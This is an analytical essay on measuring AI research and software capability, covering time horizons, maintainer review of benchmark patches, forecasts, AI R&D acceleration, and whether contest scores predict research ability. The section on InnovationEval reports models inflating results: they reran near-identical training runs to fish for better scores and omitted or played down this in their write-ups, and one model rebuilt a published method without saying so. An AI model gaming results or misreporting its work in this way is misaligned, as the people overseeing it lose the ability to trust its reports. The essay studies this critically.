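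METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Designing tests is closer to research than fixing bugs, but no program can grade the designs, and other experts might have rated them higher.

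### How the forecasts fared

Forecasters adopted each of these measures soon after it appeared. The website AI Digest asked them to predict the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, relied on both SWE-bench and task lengths.

The scenario's near-term predictions were too high. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that its trend required 85% on Verified by the end of August 2025, ten points above the actual figure. The best score was still 80.9% the following February. Faulty tests probably explain part of the gap, because a model that passed none of the 82 faulty tasks could have scored at most 83.6%. Another commenter read the scenario's chart as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. Opus 4.5, released late that year, had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, so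 its 80% horizon was almost certainly well under four hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and doubling every 129 days gives about 36, so her range covered both trends. By early March, after Opus 4.6's result, she thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

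She also doubted that the unit would mean much at that length. Teams routinely split a project of several months into parts, which they can't usefully do when debugging one small fault. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any size. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing a project well takes someone who understands all of it.

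Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations already fail on real work. One of them, which converts scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons, gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for research tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41. His figures count more against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements, because METR had warned that its tasks were much cleaner than ordinary work and that horizons in other kinds of work could differ by orders of magnitude.

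In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed indicators again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) based its new forecast on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real speed-up five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, even though the scenario's predictions for SWE-bench and time horizons in 2025 had been too high.

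A measured speed-up is much closer than any test score to what these forecasters care about, but it is the hardest of these indicators to check. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and Naam complained that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

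## From passing tests to open-ended software and research work

Work is open-ended when the goal is partly unclear, no test can settle whether it succeeded, and other people have to accept the result. A SWE-bench task has none of these features, because any patch that passes the project's tests counts as a success. The project's maintainers could still reject the same patch for any good reason. Research projects usually have all three features. In 2026 models did much worse on open-ended work than their test scores suggested, even though AI seemed to be speeding up research inside at least one leading company.

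### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a study measuring the difference between passing SWE-bench Verified's tests and satisfying maintainers. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would accept them. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

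Maintainers aren't always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate became an adjusted score of 50%. This correction is accurate if maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches and never approve a bad one. If they also approve some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches as already accepted, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted scores too low.

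Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't properly fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take a person very long.

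METR did not claim that the models couldn't have written acceptable patches. A human contributor usually gets comments and revises, while the agents had one attempt and never saw the reviews. METR expected better prompting to fix many of the problems. If one round of comments is enough to fix a patch, rejecting it takes some of the maintainer's time but doesn't make the patch worthless. The study did favor the agents in one respect, by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

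The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 50% figure may no longer hold. The study also provides little evidence about the trend. Adjusted approval rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

The gap may be wider on bigger tasks. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent that often passed every test on real software tasks but very rarely passed a manual review. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. However, METR tested only one model on 18 tasks.

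### Experienced developers working with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about 20%.

The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. The later review results make it a bit less surprising. If a model's code often passes the tests but isn't good enough to keep, a developer has to read and repair it, and someone who knows the project well may be quicker writing it from scratch.

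This result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a larger follow-up with newer tools, which by then included about 40 developers and 300 tasks. In February 2026 METR estimated that AI now saved developers from the original trial about 18% of their time, and newly recruited developers about 4%, though both uncertainty ranges included no saving. The experiment had also become harder to run, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

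The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed is probably the more lasting result. It is a good reason to doubt other estimates based on people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

### A training method the models hadn't seen

Machine-learning research is a useful test of open-ended work because models can run the experiments themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI in which an agent has to invent a new way to improve a language model that has already learned to predict text. Epoch AI compares the resulting gain with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published and the agent had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

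GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times and left out gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

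Both models reported results that overstated their progress. When they stopped improving, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Someone using these models for research would have had to check every claim, which makes the models less useful.

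Two newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. That seems right, but Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, and this looks at least as much like poor judgement about what a few failed experiments mean as poor execution.

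InnovationEval is a demanding test because it compares agents' work with SDPO, a published success that many capable researchers would presumably fail to match with the same GPU time. A comparison with one human method can't show how often agents would match a typical paper, but it does show that Sol and Fable 5 couldn't be relied on to produce a useful new method, or to admit that they hadn't.

### Two unpublished research questions

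*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research questions that, unlike the tasks in InnovationEval, come with no score to improve. The researchers took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked one of the original paper's authors to review the result as a conference submission. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

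One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a prediction model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time for experiments and full access to the web.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from the original author, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
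| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| References, compared with the human paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They set up and debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

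Both reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse at deciding which ideas to pursue. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods, but it dropped two of them after five hours because the first had shown some positive results. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small experiments on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called "a huge leap".

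Both agents could ask other AI models to review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over, although they had the time, money and tools to do so.

A weak scaffold could have caused some of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol made nearly all the same mistakes, except that it overspent. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it found a candidate worth testing properly. It did improve by finding a real dataset to work with.

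Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of agents faking or hiding results to make a paper look better. In their test, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, whereas in Epoch AI's test the same model hid its reruns. This may be because Epoch AI had asked for a higher score and there was an easy way to inflate it, but that's a guess based on only two tests.

The study's main weakness is its small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews. Both papers seem bad enough that a friendlier reviewer would also have rejected them.

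It's less clear that the result applies to the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the underlying model could do.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, rather than what an AI agent can do alone. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

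The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
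| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

An estimate of 1.9 means that a year of work produced nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

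METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. With the 1.4-times estimate, AI would add only about a third to the old pace (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32).

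Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The redactions make the report much weaker as public evidence, but they don't suggest that METR was wrong. METR had no financial stake in a high figure, since Anthropic gave it free use of its models but didn't otherwise pay for the work.

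A more basic limitation is that the index consists of benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. So the index can rise quickly while models still fall short on ordinary professional work, and progress on the index need not mean proportional progress on open-ended tasks.

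### Why research can speed up when agents can't do it alone

METR's acceleration estimate is compatible with the two failed attempts at research because the speed-up came from people working with AI. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, and researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues found broadly the same from outside.

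An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. Suppose a project takes ten days: eight for writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and two for choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If the agent does the eight days' work in one and people still do the rest, the project takes three days. Working alone, the same agent would complete the engineering but produce a bad paper, so it would fail a shadow evaluation.

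Unlike a NeurIPS question, much of a company's work on improving a model has a measurable goal, such as making training cheaper or raising a score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agree that companies already use agents productively to improve efficiency, and they expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify. They doubt that this alone will lead to explosive progress. The most important disagreement here is probably about how far a company can get by improving what it can measure, and neither shadow evaluations nor benchmark scores can settle it.

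Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that AI must be helping individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better algorithms. If a share s of the old growth came from algorithms and computing power kept growing as before, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve k times as fast, where

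$$k s + (1-s) = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

This gives 3 if algorithms supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds, which matches the range Cotra suggests.

2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Improving algorithms k times as fast then requires k² times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses values of k from 2 to 3, which give 4 to 9 times.

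3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the labour speed-up by November 2026 is therefore about 10 times.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the true overall acceleration is 1.4 times instead of 2, the first two steps require a labour speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

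Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure. This agreement is limited support because self-reported speed-ups can be unreliable. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

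AI can also speed up a job only so much when it helps with only part of it. Kwa, another METR researcher, argues that if half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and that work can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, and researchers can partly get around the limit by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

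If a fraction q of the work stays at its old speed, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/q. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on, while a threefold speed-up is possible even if AI doesn't help with up to a third of it. None of these studies measured how much time researchers spend on judgement, but a threefold speed-up is much easier to reconcile with agents that abandon good approaches after a few hours. Either METR's figure of 1.9 is somewhat too high, or AI that has a person there to correct it helps with judgement more than the shadow evaluations suggest.

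### Judgement and execution

In 2024, when models could do much less, researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that AI would automate engineering sooner than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that a model able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research. Both predictions have held up fairly well, although outsiders can only partly check the acceleration.

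They seem to have been less accurate about what would be difficult. The agents in the shadow evaluations proposed ideas that experts found reasonable, but couldn't tell which ones deserved more work, when an experiment was too small to settle anything, or whether the result was worth publishing. The models' poor results on METR's test-design task may be another example. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

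Execution isn't fully solved either. The models that passed SWE-bench tests often wrote code that maintainers wouldn't keep, and Astra and Fable 5.1 couldn't match a published method they had probably read about. But execution is easier to improve by training, because a program can often check the result.

Judgement might become trainable in the same way. The AI reviewers criticised the agents' papers for many of the right reasons, and Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could reward a model for writing papers that such reviewers accept. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside tools that the agents used recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. Developers would need to show that AI reviewers can also recognise a good paper before relying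 on them as a source of reward.

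## Whether contest and research results rise together

AI's contest scores and research results have both improved enormously since 2024. People who treat contest scores as a guide to research ability could be claiming that, among models available at the same time, those that do better in contests also do better at research and engineering. They could instead be claiming that contest milestones come before research milestones. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if every company's models improved in step, gold medals could arrive a year before the first research results, even if the model with the best contest score was no better at research than its rivals.

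### One scale for many benchmarks

The first claim requires a way to compare models across subjects. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

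$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from the reported scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 150 should score 72% on the steeper one and 59% on the other.

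Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also describes versions for mathematics and software, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and recalculate a model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model rated 160 overall. The versions can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software, because the method makes them all rise at the same pace.

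In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch AI gave Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Gaps of two or three points are small, since the 90% ranges for recent models extend about three points either side. The software gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, gave both models 62 on its index of coding agents.

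The difference between the two subjects is probably more than noise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software across most generations of Claude, but the weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A lead in mathematics is therefore a fairly unreliable sign of a lead in software, even between the two best models.

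### How much one ability explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Gemini 3's release in November 2025, found that the best single weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half of the variation between models. That sum gave positive weight to a mock version of a US mathematics contest (0.28), FrontierMath's first three tiers (0.25) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23). So a model that did well on contest problems also tended to do well on research-level problems with known answers and on repository-level tasks.

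A second weighted sum was only just distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software, and negative weight to vision tasks and FrontierMath's hardest tier. It was named "Claudiness" because Claude models had the highest values; GPT-5 had the lowest.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. This appears to strongly support using a contest score to predict performance on almost any other task.

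### Correlation that comes only from time

Much of that correlation could exist even if contest scores revealed nothing about research. Suppose contest ability and research ability both rise by 14 points a year, the pace at which Epoch AI found the best ECI score rising after September 2024. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the two scatters are independent. A model that is unusually good at contests for its date is then no more likely to be unusually good at research. But if the models come out evenly over T years, the correlation between the two abilities is

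$$r = \frac{V}{V + 3^2}, \qquad V = \frac{(14T)^2}{12}$$

The correlation is 0.88 over two years and 0.10 over three months. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, run from a 2019 model to one from late 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

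A fairer comparison uses models of about the same age. Four of the models in Cline's olympiad test came out within six weeks of each other:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Points on the 2026 IMO problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157 | 35 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16 June | 152 | 21 |

The four models rank in almost the same order on both measures, and release dates can't explain this, because Fable 5 is the oldest. Four models is a small sample, but the similar rankings suggest that an olympiad score carries some information about general ability.

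In October, expert reviewers for First Proof judged the system built on Kimi K3 generally less capable at research mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, a December 2025 model that Epoch AI rates two points below Kimi K3. That difference is within the margin of error, but First Proof concluded that models anyone can download were much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, test scores will overstate research ability most for the models tuned most heavily for the tests.

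### When one test is too easy and the other too hard

The ECI formula also shows why top scores are uninformative. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model needs 0.4 more points of capability to go from 50% to 51%, but 7 more to go from 98% to 99%. A perfect score sets no upper limit on capability. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

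Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41 and 42 out of 42 on the IMO problems, but neither solved any of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. These tests could not separate the two models because the olympiad was too easy for them and the Erdős problems were too hard.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. On its own, this is weak evidence that Astra is better than Sol. If the two models were equally good, and each of the two successes was equally likely to go to either, Astra would get both with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If all five models in the test were equally good, the chance that the same model would get both would be 20%.

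Luck is a much worse explanation for Astra's ten successes in ten attempts at the two conjectures. Epoch AI reports that six were at one conjecture and four at the other. Someone who starts with no idea of the success rate would estimate a 7/8 chance of another success after six in a row, and a 5/6 chance after four. An equally good model would then fail at both conjectures only about 2% of the time (1/8 × 1/6), and four other models did fail at both. It is harder to say whether Astra was better at research generally, since success on two problems could depend on one or two techniques that happen to suit it.

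First Proof's third batch separated models much better, because Astra scored seven out of ten and the Kimi K3 system solved nothing.

### The order of events

The second claim depends on which results came first. The table shows the timing of each result in rounded months from July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores.

| Date | Contests | Research mathematics | Months from the 2025 gold |
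|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 28 points at the IMO, one short of gold | | −12 |
| July 2025 | 35 points at the IMO, gold | | 0 |
| February 2026 | | About five correct proofs from OpenAI in First Proof's first batch | 7 |
| March 2026 | | First solution to a FrontierMath open problem | 8 |
| 20 May 2026 | | Unit distance conjecture disproved | 10 |
| June 2026 | | Six or seven of ten problems in First Proof's second batch | 11 |
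| July 2026 | 42 points at the IMO; first place in both AtCoder finals | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three dimensions (19 July) | 12 |
| 1 August 2026 | | OpenAI's ten results | 12 |
| September 2026 | | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4; two of 68 Erdős conjectures | 14 |
| 6 October 2026 | | OpenAI's 372 groups of results | 15 |
| 18 October 2026 | | Local smoothing conjecture proved | 15 |
| 20 November 2026 | | Riemann hypothesis proved | 16 |

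Olympiad gold came first, ten months before the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom count among the results that marked a watershed for AI in mathematics. The perfect score came two months after that disproof, and the Jacobian counterexample appeared three days after the students finished their second contest paper. A forecaster who waited for a perfect score before taking AI research seriously would have missed the start of it.

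Part of the reason is that the IMO takes place only once a year. A model that could have scored 42 in March 2026 had no new IMO paper to attempt. A yearly contest can't give reliable warning of anything that follows within a few months.

In programming the order is much less clear. AI systems won gold at the IOI and solved every problem at the ICPC finals in 2025, but their most impressive contest win, at the AtCoder finals, didn't come until July 2026. Three months earlier, a model had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly saturating that repository-level test. Open-ended work lagged behind both. In October, the leading models Epoch AI tested still couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

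### What people said in July 2025

Daniel Litt said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not clearly on the horizon (reproduced in Willison, 2025), and the proof came 16 months after he said it. Taken literally, his statement may still have been right, because an event can happen soon even if nobody had good reason to expect it. His bet with Besiroglu is a better test of his views because it had odds and a deadline, and he conceded it early.

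His caution that the obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been, looks better in hindsight than his warning against "over-indexing on recent (amazing) progress".

Litt's argument that research takes far longer than a contest problem was reasonable, and extrapolating from benchmarks would have supported it. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by about 19 points in 16 months. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The horizon would therefore double nearly four times, from the hour and a half of an olympiad problem to about 20 hours. METR's horizons mostly concern software, and the companies' internal models were ahead of the public ones, but neither fact plausibly explains the gap between 20 hours and a problem that had been open since 1859. The time people need for a piece of mathematics seems to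 have been a poor guide to when AI would manage it.

Kevin Buzzard expressed uncertainty and did not make a forecast, so the later results don't count against him. Andy Jiang suggested that a gold-level model would already be useful to researchers, which was probably premature, since Litt thought AI tools were helping little six months later.

The best warnings of the Riemann proof were other research results, and they came late. On 8 September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. Four weeks later, OpenAI's release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and nobody had previously ruled out more than a narrowing sliver at its edges.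 The new result, with its mirror image, ruled out a quarter of the strip. According to the number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, no one had imagined proving this without also getting the full hypothesis. The full proof followed just over six weeks later.

### A leading indicator or a common cause

AI reached olympiad gold in the summer of 2025, before the unit distance disproof. That order is weaker evidence of a link between contest and research results than it looks, because it has happened only once. Almost everything else AI first did that summer also came before the disproof, including things unrelated to mathematics.

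A common cause alone could explain why contest results come before research results. If one underlying ability rises steadily and drives both, AI will pass the easier test first, and the delay will be the difference in difficulty divided by the rate of progress. Suppose research milestones were 14 ECI points harder than an IMO gold. At 14 points a year, they would come one year later. Epoch AI estimates that models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a forecaster using that older rate would have expected a delay of more than two years. The difference in difficulty is even harder to estimate, because nobody can measure how hard the Riemann hypothesis is for a machine until a machine has proved it, so a medal could indicate that research results are coming without indicating when.

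The common cause is also uncertain. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one a gold medal would mainly show that a company had invested in mathematics, and research ability would follow only if the company invested in that too.

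Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Kimi K3's failure at First Proof also fits that view. However, OpenAI said its 2025 gold came from general-purpose techniques, and a company that spends heavily on contest problems may also be improving reasoning that research needs. Contest and research ability probably overlap enough to make a contest score informative, but with enough specialisation to make it misleading for particular models.

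Assessments of AI models' mathematical ability can be misleading about a particular company, as Anthropic's record shows. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Claude as relatively weak at mathematics. Within about six months, people working with Claude models had disproved the Jacobian conjecture and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The May assessment wasn't necessarily wrong, because these models were newer and an expert guided the Riemann proof. But someone using it to guess which company's models would produce such results first would probably have picked OpenAI.

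Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained for, and seeing whether the scores still follow the general index. But it points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.
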